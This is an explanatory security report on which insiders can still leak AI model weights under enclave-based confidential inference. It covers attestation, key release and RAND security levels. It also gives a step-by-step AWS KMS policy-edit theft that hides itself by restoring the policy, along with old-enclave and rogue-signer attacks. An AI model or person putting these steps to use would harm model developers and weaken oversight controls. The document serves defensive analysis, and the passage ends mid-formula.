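# Who can still leak AI model weights after hardware isolation: enclave code authors, build systems and key policy administrators

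## How weights are locked to attested code, and who can still unlock them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they determine what the model can do. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, a trade-press article from about 2023, described the weights of Anthropic's model Claude as one terabyte-sized file. Developers can now keep such a file encrypted everywhere except inside specially shielded hardware, and can release the decryption key only to software that someone has approved in advance. This puts the weights out of reach of most employees and of the cloud company that owns the machines. But some of the people who write, build or approve the software, or who control the key, can still get the weights out.

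### Why one copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids those costs and doesn't need the data or research behind the model. The thief pays only for the computing time to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief must also know the model's architecture, but RAND thought the structure of the weights might reveal it. The stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and the owner cannot take it back. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

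Weights are easier to guard than know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that research techniques are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, while weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a few secured servers. A company can also lock the weights away and still sell the model's answers because, as RAND observed, most uses of a model don't require free read access to the whole file.

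### Who can read the weights in an ordinary deployment

Ordinary encryption protects the weights on disk and on the network, but not while they are in use, because a computer needs their actual values to do the arithmetic that answers a prompt. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, judged that methods for computing on encrypted numbers were not yet practical at the scale of AI inference (running a trained model). The decrypted weights therefore stay in memory while the model is in service.

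On a normal server, the operating system controls that memory. In a cloud, the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, also controls it. Garcia-Tobin and Knight note in *Elevating Security with Arm CCA* that highly privileged users frequently have unrestricted access to memory and can replace system programs. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, writes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider can read the memory of the virtual machines it hosts. The people who can copy the weights therefore include the developer's infrastructure administrators, engineers who can log in to an inference server or change the program on it, the cloud provider's administrators, and anyone who takes over one of their accounts.

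### Enclaves, measurement and attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a process or virtual machine whose memory the hardware shields from the operating system, the hypervisor and their administrators. Intel's SGX shields single processes, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX shield whole virtual machines. The chip generates a new key each time an enclave starts, encrypts the enclave's memory with it, and destroys the key when the enclave stops (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). An administrator who dumps the memory gets ciphertext. Some AI accelerators offer similar protection. Trask and colleagues used one, an Nvidia H100, to run Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite against another organisation's secret test questions.

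ANSSI concluded that hardware isolation is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. Hardware vendors also exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise.

Shielding alone would protect a thief's program as well as the owner's. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the enclave. A hash function turns any file into a short string that is always the same for that file. Changing one bit of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. In a virtual machine, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application.

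Attestation gives a remote party the measurement in a form it can check. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The chip then signs a report containing the measurement. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) gives the standard names for the parties: the attester is the machine being checked, the verifier checks its report, the relying party acts on the result, and the reference value provider, typically the software's vendor, supplies the measurements the verifier should expect.

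### One key release, step by step

A key management service (KMS) holds the key that decrypts the weights. It applies a key release policy, which specifies which measurements, signers or versions qualify for the key. Below, *K* is the key, *m* is the enclave's measurement, and *pk* and *sk* are a public key and the matching private key. The basic sequence in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper runs as follows.

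1. The host machine copies the encrypted weights into the enclave, where they are useless without *K*.
2. The enclave creates a temporary key pair (*pk*, *sk*). The private half *sk* never leaves its shielded memory.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains both *m* and *pk*.
4. The enclave sends the report to the KMS, which checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares *m* with the policy.
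5. If the policy allows *m*, the KMS encrypts *K* to *pk* and sends back the result.
6. The enclave uses *sk* to recover *K*, decrypts the weights and starts serving the model.

The signature has to cover *pk* because every message passes through the untrusted host. If the enclave sent *pk* separately, the host could substitute its own public key and decrypt *K*. The host might also replay an old report, so Trask and colleagues have the verifier supply a random number that the new report must include.

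Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe a prototype on Microsoft's cloud with Intel hardware and an encrypted model. Their prototype splits the work of the KMS among three components. An Intel service evaluates the chip's report and issues a token, a key broker checks the token against its policy, and a separate key manager releases the key only if a second, independent policy also permits it. The broker still has an administrator, whose name and password are stored in an unencrypted configuration file in the demonstration. Bartock and colleagues tell production users to delete this file after setup.

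### Code identity and code behaviour

Every check in this sequence is a comparison, such as whether the signature matches the manufacturer's certificate or whether *m* is on the list. No step examines what the program will do with the weights once it has them. Attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*.

Suppose the approved program decrypts the weights, answers prompts correctly, and also sends the weights out in small pieces alongside its answers. The chip measures this program accurately and signs an accurate report. The measurement is on the KMS's list, so the KMS releases *K*, and the program leaks the weights without any component malfunctioning.

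*Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, a 2023 article by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and other Microsoft researchers, describes a similar case involving users' conversations. A service provider, possibly under pressure from a local authority, runs a variant of its program that silently forwards what users type, and presents it as a security update. The provider signs the variant, the hardware attests it, and users see nothing odd in the replies. The same method would work for leaking weights.

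A measurement may also describe only how the enclave started. ANSSI warns that a running enclave can add memory pages that the attestation report does not reflect. Trask and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which the enclave's software includes a remote login service that an administrator could use to change the code after the chip has signed its report. The report would still be correct, because the measured software included the login service.

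Reading the source code first is only a partial remedy. A reviewer has to know that the reviewed source produced the measured binary, which requires a reproducible build (one that yields the same binary, bit for bit, from the same source in the same specified environment). Even then, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues argue, experts find critical flaws in code many years after its release, and cloud services often change weekly.

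Two of the 2026 papers also try to provide assurances about behaviour. Imamura runs automated audits inside an enclave and has the hardware sign the verdict together with a hash of the source code. The signed verdict establishes only that a particular tool with particular settings gave a particular result, so a developer could run many audits and present only the favourable ones. Trask and colleagues let each party hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This directly restricts what the hidden code can do, provided whoever compiled the list made no mistakes.

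Both proposals assume two organisations that do not fully trust each other. A developer protecting weights from its own staff has a harder problem, because the people who write the program, supply the expected measurements and run the KMS may all work for the same company. The KMS cannot distinguish a decision made by the company from one made by a single employee with the right account.

### The trusted computing base and the insider

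The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the weights to stay secret. ANSSI divides it into the manufacturer's part, which is the processor and its firmware, and a user-provided part, which is whatever runs inside the enclave. Enclaves shrink the TCB by removing the host's operating system and hypervisor. Trask and colleagues list layers that remain: firmware, the guest operating system's kernel, the startup system, the container software and the application. A vulnerability in any of these could undo the protection. Cloud companies often supply some of the user-provided part themselves, namely the firmware that boots a confidential virtual machine, and do not always let customers inspect it. Xie and colleagues also count the software that checks the attestation as part of the TCB, because a verifier with the wrong expected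 measurement will accept the wrong program.

People can change each of these components. An insider is anyone whose authorised access is used to steal the weights. Some insiders act for money or conviction, and others act under coercion. The term also covers an employee who doesn't know that someone else has taken over their account to commit the theft. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes bribes, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, and tricking staff out of their credentials. The experts it interviewed disagreed about much else, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The definition excludes a programmer's honest mistake, although that can leave the same opening for an outsider.

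### Who keeps the power

Host administrators lose the most access under this arrangement. They can still switch off an enclave or copy the encrypted weights, but they can no longer get the decrypted weights by reading the enclave's memory unless they break the hardware's protections. Staff who handle the weights before encryption, during training or fine-tuning, keep their access unless that work also moves into enclaves.

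The people who write and review enclave code decide what happens to the decrypted weights. The enclave needs a channel to the outside for prompts and answers, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that the program never leak the weights through it. Where the policy lists exact measurements, an author acting alone must get a harmful change past review and then get someone to approve the new measurement. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) says open source code and professional audits are not enough on their own, and calls for further ways to hold those who write or review the code accountable.

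Reviewers read source code, but the chip measures the compiled binary, so whoever controls the build system can add code that no reviewer saw. Signers hold the private signing key that marks enclave code as approved. If the KMS policy accepts any program from a given signer, that signer, or anyone who steals the signing key, can authorise a new program without changing the policy.

A policy administrator who can edit the release rule may not need to tamper with any enclave code, because they can grant decryption to another program or to an ordinary account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that anyone with this right can technically decrypt the weights. Anyone who can change who holds the right can do the same. They would still need the encrypted file, but the design allows that file to be stored under weaker protection, on the assumption that nobody can decrypt it without the key.

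Every attestation depends on the chip vendor. If a vendor's root keys leaked, someone could forge reports for code that never ran in an enclave. The vendor's lowest-level firmware is also closed, so customers cannot rebuild it and compare. Trask and colleagues accept this dependence as unavoidable, but note that every user of the hardware gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator cannot alter it to target one customer.

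## The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design for confidential inference

The clearest public design for such a system is the June 2025 white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. It is a reference design and does not describe what Anthropic runs. In a companion post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic called the work early and said it was too soon to predict what would come of it. The white paper builds on RAND's 2024 report and is not independent of it. Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, notes that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

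### The three components

The white paper assumes three parties: the model owner, the user who sends prompts, and the service provider that owns the machines. Its first component, the inference service, runs on the provider's host, where the provider's programs start the enclave and carry its messages. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program inside the enclave to be a generic loader that contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could reverse-engineer it. One loader can then serve many models and rarely needs to change, which gives insiders fewer chances to add malicious code.

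Most of the arithmetic happens on a separate accelerator chip, so the weights must be sent there. Some accelerators have their own enclaves and can receive the weights encrypted. For others, the processor's enclave sends the weights unencrypted, which the white paper describes as "not airtight". Anthropic was working on a version for accelerators without full support. It uses a small trusted loader that runs in its own virtual machine and accepts only programs signed by the company's continuous integration server. This server automatically builds and tests code, and is supposed to sign only what several engineers have reviewed, but anyone who can reconfigure it may be able to get unreviewed code signed. Anthropic also expected to rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building, so it would still have to trust some of their staff.

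The second component, model provisioning, encrypts the finished weights and gives control of the key to a KMS. The location of the KMS determines who can edit the release policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when the inference service needs to decrypt the weights.

The third component is the environment where programmers write, compile, package and measure the enclave program. It brings in outside code, including the base image, the language interpreter, the libraries and the compiler. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base image and auditing anything that must be added. They cite a 2016 conference talk showing that enclave build tools had been downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have tampered with them.

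Companies have since moved towards running models on customers' premises without giving customers the weights, a use the white paper foresaw. In September 2026 the confidential computing company Opaque released an open standard for this (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). A key broker releases the decryption key only to attested software that meets conditions the model's builder has signed, and the builder can withdraw access later. Anthropic bought Opaque the following month (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). In December, Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic began offering Claude inside customers' data centres (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). Opaque's standard protects the model from the customer, but the builder's own staff still decide which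 software to approve.

### What the design assumes about attackers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker fully controls every machine in the inference system, including the host that starts the enclave, as well as the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. A hacker or an insider could gain this control. Each of the three parties also treats the other two as attackers. The goal, taken from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, is only to make reading an enclave's contents not worthwhile for an attacker, though it may remain possible.

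The assumption cannot extend to the build environment or the KMS policy. Both are outside the enclave, and an attacker who controls either one can get the weights, so the developer has to defend them by other means.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic and introduced. Systemic risks are flaws in the underlying technology: the chip, hypervisor, accelerator or cryptography, or a component sabotaged at the vendor. A developer can patch promptly, and RAND recommends that owners of the most sensitive models also employ experts to look for unknown flaws. Introduced risks come from how a developer designs, builds or configures its own system. One example is allowing the enclave to run in debug mode, which lets an attacker watch the program at work. If the weights can be decrypted in that mode, they can probably be decrypted outside the enclave too. Another is leaving a retired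 enclave version with access to the key. The recommended remedies are layered defences, security reviews and tests by hired attackers.

The threat from a developer's own insiders comes mostly through introduced risks, but the white paper says little about such insiders. Its list of introduced risks includes bugs in the enclave program and programmers' hacked workstations, but not a programmer who deliberately plants a leak. It mentions recruited insiders only in connection with the KMS.

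### Why every party should see the source, and no party should control the build

The enclave program handles one party's weights and another party's prompts, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit its source code. The code can be shared-source, which lets the model owner and the service provider read it, or open-source, which lets users read it too. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere plans to open-source its full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm it does not log, export or leak data.

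This openness probably protects users' data more than it protects weights. Of the three parties, only the model owner has a direct stake in finding code that leaks the weights. The provider and the users are looking for code that leaks prompts. Outside auditors may still notice a weight leak planted by one of the owner's employees, even though they are not looking for one.

An audit of the source also gives the other parties little assurance if one interested party compiles the binary, even if nobody hacks the build servers. If the model owner compiles the enclave program, the provider and the users cannot tell whether the owner added a function that reveals their data. If the provider compiles it, the owner cannot tell whether the binary leaks the weights. The main remedy is for each party to build the program separately and compare results, which requires a reproducible build. Otherwise,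 the parties can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or adopt a binary that an outside maintainer has built and others have checked.

The same reasoning applies within a single company. If the team that writes the enclave program also runs the only build, the company's security team is in the same position as the distrustful provider.

### What RAND asks at its highest levels

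RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Security Level 3 (SL3) is the first to cover insiders, such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

Confidential computing enters at SL4, with three conditions:

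- The enclave resists physical attack. In mid-2024, enclaves on GPUs did not.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the enclave and exists nowhere else.
- The enclave runs only prespecified, audited and signed code, which outputs the model's response and nothing else.

The condition on keys rules out the white paper's basic arrangement, in which an external KMS holds the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that the condition effectively requires a KMS inside the enclave. They add that some current enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key might have to stay in the memory of an enclave that never shuts down. An outside administrator would then have no key to release. The enclave's code would determine who gets the key, so control over it would pass to the people who write and approve that code.

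SL5 adds stronger protection against enclave code authors. RAND wants the weights themselves, not only their keys, to stay inside devices modelled on hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant boxes that use a secret without revealing it. Such a device could run the model and fine-tune it in limited ways, but its hardware would block it from outputting the weights, so signing bad code would not be enough to extract them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

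SL5 also forbids any way of recovering a lost key, so losing the key means losing that copy of the weights. Despite this drawback, the rule removes a kind of access that worried RAND. Experts had described systems with many layers of defence in which a few people, for example in operations or the legal department, still had emergency access to every key.

### Keeping the weights from their owner

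For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the owner cannot access them directly. Their own design assumes that training and fine-tuning have already finished, usually outside any enclave, and that the weights are unencrypted in the owner's storage. Anyone who can copy the weights from that storage, or from an insecure backup, does not need to attack the enclave.

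Anthropic and Pattern Labs offer two remedies but treat the details of both as out of scope. The owner can harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version exists. The weights are still exposed until then, and attestation cannot prove that nobody kept a copy. Alternatively, the owner can train and encrypt the model inside an enclave, so that no unencrypted file exists outside it.

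Either remedy would conflict with how researchers work. RAND observed that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) gives its users full access to the weights. RAND's SL3 controls would put reviewed interfaces between users and the weights, and would let no more than 20 people copy the weights. Each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

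### Who can change what

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to its confidential computing software, lists a malicious program from the model provider and a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the technology does not stop. NVIDIA also gives one party control of the serving code, the key policy and the list of approved measurements, though different people within that party may hold each power. The table separates their roles and adds the outsiders they depend on.

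| Role | What the role can change | Trace it leaves | Control that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | What the enclave program does with decrypted weights | Code changes under the author's account | Approval by at least two people; a 24-hour wait; a small program |
| Reviewer | Whether a harmful change goes through | Approval record | A second reviewer; outside audit; no way to bypass review |
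| Dependency maintainer | Libraries, base image, interpreter or build tools | Upstream release history; a new version number in the build | Few dependencies; audit of everything they in turn depend on |
| Build operator | The binary, without touching the source | Build logs; a binary that does not match the source | Independent rebuild and comparison; hardened build servers |
| Signer | Which binaries count as approved | A signature on the binary; a signing log, if one exists | Signing only after review by several engineers |
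| Provisioning staff | Where unencrypted weights go before encryption | Storage access logs; nothing after a copy leaves the network | Few people with copying rights; approval for each copy; destruction of plaintext or training inside an enclave |
| Policy administrator | Which programs or accounts may decrypt | Records of policy edits and decryptions | Few editors; joint approval; a KMS inside the enclave |
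| Chip vendor | Firmware, isolation and the keys behind attestation | Firmware version in the attestation report; little or nothing if someone steals a key | Vetted suppliers; prompt patching; formal verification of critical hardware |

Most of these controls come from RAND and the white paper, and several have known limits. Without RAND's 24-hour wait, an attacker who had taken over several employees' devices could propose and approve a change overnight. The wait gives honest colleagues time to object, but it helps only if someone looks at the change and understands it. For build systems, RAND asks for Level 3 of SLSA, an industry specification for recording how software was built. RAND warns that SLSA does not cover a program's dependencies and does not rule out tampering with the source or malicious code from the supplier.

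A build operator or policy administrator may also be able to edit the logs that contain these traces. At SL4, RAND wants monitoring logs to pass through one-way hardware links to a separate network, where nobody can alter them. Theft of a chip's attestation key is harder to detect because, as Pogorelec points out, a valid signature looks the same whether or not an attacker has extracted the key. Even a perfect log of a policy edit may not reveal it in time, since an administrator could decrypt the weights minutes after making the change. Requiring a second approval before the edit takes effect can stop the theft, while the log mainly helps investigators identify who did it.

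## AWS key policies and the administrators who can edit them

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker could use a policy administrator's power to steal model weights on AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account and finds the encrypted weights in storage, along with the key that protects them. With "a simple policy edit", the attacker gains permission to use the key and decrypts the weights. The attack doesn't involve the enclave, whose code and attestation remain correct. An employee who already holds such an account could do the same without breaking in.

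### How AWS ties a key to an enclave

AWS Nitro Enclaves are locked-down virtual machines that run on memory and processors set aside by a parent server. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, says that AWS's hypervisor isolates the enclave and signs its attestation. Customers must therefore trust AWS completely, because it both runs the machines and vouches for them. With Intel's SGX, by contrast, Intel vouches for an enclave that a separate cloud provider runs. Nitro Enclaves offer a developer protection from its own server administrators, but not from AWS.

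A master key in AWS KMS never leaves the service, and KMS accepts at most 4,096 bytes of plaintext per request, according to Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026). Model weights are far larger than that, so the developer asks KMS for a data key, *K*, in both plain and encrypted form. The developer encrypts the weights with the plain copy, deletes that copy, and stores the encrypted copy with the weights, so whoever runs this step briefly holds *K* in plain form.

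When an enclave starts, it sends KMS the encrypted *K* with its attestation document. AWS explains that if the policy allows the request, KMS returns *K* encrypted to the enclave's public key.

The policy limits decryption through condition keys, which compare values in the attestation document with those in the policy. A request without a valid attestation document fails the condition, according to AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*. The values come from platform configuration registers (PCRs), which each hold one measurement. The table is based on AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*. In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on.

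| Register | What it measures |
|---|---|
| PCR0 | The whole enclave image |
| PCR1 | The operating system kernel and startup files |
| PCR2 | The application |
| PCR3 | The role assigned to the parent server |
| PCR4 | The identity number of the parent server |
| PCR8 | The certificate used to sign the image |

PCR3 and PCR4 describe the server, so a policy that checks only those two would admit any program running there. PCR0 identifies the program, but Trail of Bits found that AWS joins the parts of the image end to end before hashing them, so someone could move bytes from one part to the next without changing PCR0. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this but recommends checking PCR1 and PCR2 as well.

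KMS must also refuse enclaves in debug mode, which exposes the running program. According to AWS, every register is set to zero in that mode, so a policy that requires a real PCR0 value refuses debug enclaves automatically. Anjuna's vendor guide, *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, lists PCR3 and PCR4 as exceptions that keep their real values. If Anjuna is right, a policy that checks only the server through those registers would also admit a debug enclave.

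### A policy edit, step by step

Suppose an AI company's key has the policy below, where *H* is the PCR0 value of the approved enclave and Dana is a key administrator.

```
Permission: serve the model
  who:      inference role
  may:      decrypt
  only if:  attested PCR0 = H

Permission: administer the key
  who:      Dana
  may:      change this policy
```

Dana cannot decrypt anything under this policy, but can add a permission:

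```
Permission: temporary
  who:      Dana
  may:      decrypt
```

AWS allows a request if any one permission covers it and no rule denies it. The condition on *H* limits only the inference role, so KMS now decrypts *K* for Dana and returns it unencrypted. Dana then restores the old policy text, which again appears to let only the approved enclave decrypt. Dana still has *K* and can use it on a copy of the weights without contacting KMS again, even if the master key is later replaced.

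AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, would contain three entries:

| Call | What the entry shows |
|---|---|
| Policy change | Dana's account, the time, the network address and the new policy text |
| Decryption | Dana's account and the time, with no attestation details |
| Policy change | Dana's account, the time and the original policy text |

The sample log entry in AWS's *PutKeyPolicy* gives the time to the second and includes the submitted policy, so an investigator could see the extra permission even after Dana had removed it. According to AWS's *Monitoring attested requests*, log entries for attested requests include fields from the attestation document that other entries lack. On a key that only enclaves should use, a decryption entry without those fields is a strong sign of theft.

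Changes to a KMS policy can take a little while to spread through AWS's systems, which might delay Dana slightly, but the theft could still be over before anyone reads the first log entry. Automated alerts help people notice sooner. Elastic's *AWS KMS Key Policy Updated via PutKeyPolicy* rule flags successful policy edits, but Elastic warns that security and platform teams make such edits legitimately, so someone still has to compare the old and new text. Prowler's *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced* checks policies for decryption permissions that lack an attestation condition. It would flag Dana's temporary permission only if it ran before Dana restored the old text.

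### Pinning a hash or a signer

A policy that pins PCR0 admits exactly one build, so someone must edit it at every release. Containment Chamber's *Enclave Operations*, a guide to running software in Nitro Enclaves, describes removing the old build's hash as the last step of an update, once every server runs the new version. Until then, the policy accepts both builds. If nobody removes the old hash and the old build has a security flaw, an attacker can start the old enclave and exploit the flaw to get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

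A policy can instead pin PCR8, which admits any image signed with a particular certificate. Containment Chamber expects PCR8 to change only every few years. The developer can therefore remove nearly everyone's right to edit the policy, but must then protect the signing key, as Trail of Bits points out. If a signer approved a program that leaks the weights, its decryption request would look like an ordinary attested one in the log. The log entry would include the PCR0 value, so the developer could spot the unknown build by comparing every logged value with its list of releases, but only after KMS had released *K*. AWS recommends pinning PCR3 along with PCR8, so that a rogue signer must also get the program onto a server with the right role.

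Signer pinning also lets old versions of an image keep using the key, a problem that minimum-version rules address on some other hardware. Certificate expiry roughly limits how long an old version can be started, because AWS refuses to start an image whose certificate has expired. But PCR8 is a hash of the certificate itself, so each replacement certificate requires a policy edit, and short-lived certificates would bring back some of the edits that signer pinning was meant to avoid.

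The signing key needs its own protection. In 2024 Trail of Bits criticised AWS's official signing method, which required developers to put the private key on a cloud server and didn't tell them to add a passphrase. Trail of Bits preferred signing on an offline machine. By 2026 AWS also supported signing with a key held in KMS. Such a key is harder to steal, but it also has a policy, and the policy's administrator could grant themselves the right to sign.

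A developer can require both PCR0 and PCR8. A rogue signer would then need a policy administrator's help, but a rogue administrator could still act alone, because one policy edit can bypass both conditions. Requiring only PCR8, which identifies the signer, makes most sense where several people must approve each signature. Otherwise it replaces one powerful administrator with one powerful signer, and theft by the signer would look more like normal operation.

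### Who controls the administrators

AWS's *Default key policy* describes separate roles for administering a key and using it, but AWS warns that key administrators can give themselves permissions they lack. They can edit the policy, as Dana did, or create a grant, which is a permission stored outside the policy text. Where the company uses tags or aliases to decide access, anyone who can change those labels can also change who has access to the key. An alert that covers only policy edits would miss grants and label changes.

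Account administrators may be able to grant access to the key without editing its policy, because AWS's default policy lets them do so through the account's general permission system. Trail of Bits gives an example of a policy that appears to be locked to one enclave. One statement requires the right PCR0, while another gives full access to the account's "root". The second statement lets any role decrypt without attestation if an account administrator has given that role permission to use the key, because "root" here means the whole account, not just the root user who ultimately owns it. The developer can fix this by naming a specific administrator instead, or by adding an AWS condition that limits the statement to the root user.

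The root user has more authority than any other user in the account, and nobody can delete it without deleting the account. But an AWS customer can write a key policy that leaves out the root user. If the policy's only administrator then leaves and someone deletes the administrator's user account, the company has to ask AWS Support to restore access to the key.

This recovery service is a way around the policy. Wittig (2024), in *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation*, described how an account administrator shut out by a key policy could gain control of the key through AWS Support. AWS checked the request using account details that the same administrator could change. Wittig suggested blocking changes to those details with a service control policy, a restriction that a company sets for all the accounts in its AWS organisation. The people who administer the organisation can lift that restriction,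 so they could also get the weights.

Fewer people can edit the key policy if the developer keeps the key in a separate AWS account. AWS does not let anyone edit a key policy from a different account, so administrators of the inference servers could not change it. The few people who run the key's account still could, as could anyone who took over their logins.

### Azure and Google

AWS keeps the master key inside KMS, whereas Microsoft's Azure can release the protected key itself to an enclave. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes how the developer creates an exportable key in a tamper-resistant module and attaches a release policy. Microsoft's attestation service examines the enclave and issues claims about it, and the key vault releases the key if the claims match the policy.

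These policies vary in how much they check. One Microsoft example requires an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine that Azure considers compliant, but does not specify which program it must run. According to Microsoft, a separate access policy controls which machines may request the key. With only these two checks, anyone who could run their own program on an authorised machine might obtain the key. A stricter example in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* releases the key only to an SGX enclave with a specified signer.

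Azure also lets a developer make a release policy immutable, so nobody can change it afterward. Policies are mutable by default, according to Microsoft's *az keyvault key*. An immutable policy would have stopped an edit like Dana's, but it governs only the export of the key. Decryption inside the vault is a separate operation with its own permission, so the developer also needs to leave it off the key's list of permitted operations.

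Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes three separate roles. A workload author writes the program, an operator runs it, and a resource owner decides which programs may use the data. Google's attestation service issues a token that describes the running program. A workload identity pool checks the token against the owner's conditions and, if it passes, gives the program access to the key. Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* applies this design to an AI model that one company owns and another runs.

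The owner can require an exact image hash, a signature, or a particular storage location, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*. Google's example of a location ends in the label "latest". A policy that checked only this location would let anyone who could upload a new image there get it approved. Signatures can divide power better. In a Google tutorial, an auditor or the data's owner holds the signing key, so the program's author cannot approve it alone.

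These protections depend on the parties being separate. Inside one AI company, a single cloud administrator might control the program, the identity pool and the permissions on the key. Google also leaves attacks through third-party software out of scope and assumes that resource owners have audited the image. NCC Group, a security company that reviewed Confidential Space, excluded attacks in which the workload author collaborates. It recommended that Google advise customers on managing the identity pool securely, since changing the pool can admit a different program.

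### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS, of which the cloud provider's own service is the most convenient and often includes attestation checks. But the provider can technically reach the key, and so can anyone who takes over the developer's cloud account. Trail of Bits says the encrypted connection from a Nitro Enclave probably ends before it reaches the tamper-resistant module inside KMS, so AWS insiders could in theory interfere with the traffic.

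The developer can instead run a KMS on its own machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which seems too strong when the attacker is an insider. The developer no longer has to trust the cloud account's administrators, but its own staff still run the machine and could change its rules or software.

They also have to write and maintain the attestation checks, and mistakes there could release the key to the wrong program. Trail of Bits found flaws in AWS's own C software development kit for connecting enclaves to KMS that let the parent server attack the enclave, and it advises against using the kit.

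RAND's condition on keys effectively requires a KMS inside the enclave from SL4 upwards. Such a KMS has no outside policy to edit, but it makes updates harder. A new version of the enclave has a new measurement and cannot read the old version's memory, so the old version's code must include a key release policy that sets when to hand over the key. If this policy is too strict, the developer may be unable to move the key to a repaired version.

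### Remedies and their costs

Separating key administrators from key users is easy and prevents accidental use of the key. It also forces a dishonest administrator to make a visible change before decrypting. The administrator can make that change alone, however, so the separation does not stop the theft. Trail of Bits suggests requiring multi-factor authentication for critical operations, which makes a stolen password less useful but still lets one administrator act alone.

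A rule that explicitly denies unattested decryption is stronger, because in AWS a denial overrides any permission. Containment Chamber's *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal* includes such a rule in the key policy, but anyone who can edit that policy could delete the rule. If the company sets the denial for its whole AWS organisation, a key administrator cannot remove it. But if a legitimate recovery job needs to decrypt outside an enclave in an emergency, staff must then ask an organisation administrator to make an exception, which a thief could also use.

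A stricter option is to block edits to the policy itself. Trail of Bits describes an AWS key policy that forbids everyone from changing it. The developer must override a safety check to install it, and must separately close other routes to the key, such as grants. If the policy pins the hash of a build, it will never accept a new one, so even fixing a bug becomes difficult. The developer would need to encrypt the weights under a new key and destroy the old key, so that an attacker could not use the flawed build to decrypt an old copy of the weights. If the policy pins the signer instead, updates remain easy, but the signer permanently keeps the power to approve builds that can use the key.

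Even this policy is not fully immutable, because AWS Support can restore the default. Trail of Bits knew of no public log of such resets comparable to the one Apple keeps for its enclave software. Azure documents no way to undo its immutable setting, so the setting protects better against insiders but makes mistakes harder to fix.

A quorum requires several people to act together. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, splits *K* into *n* shares, of which any *k* can restore it. The developer treats *K* as a number and chooses a random polynomial

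f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

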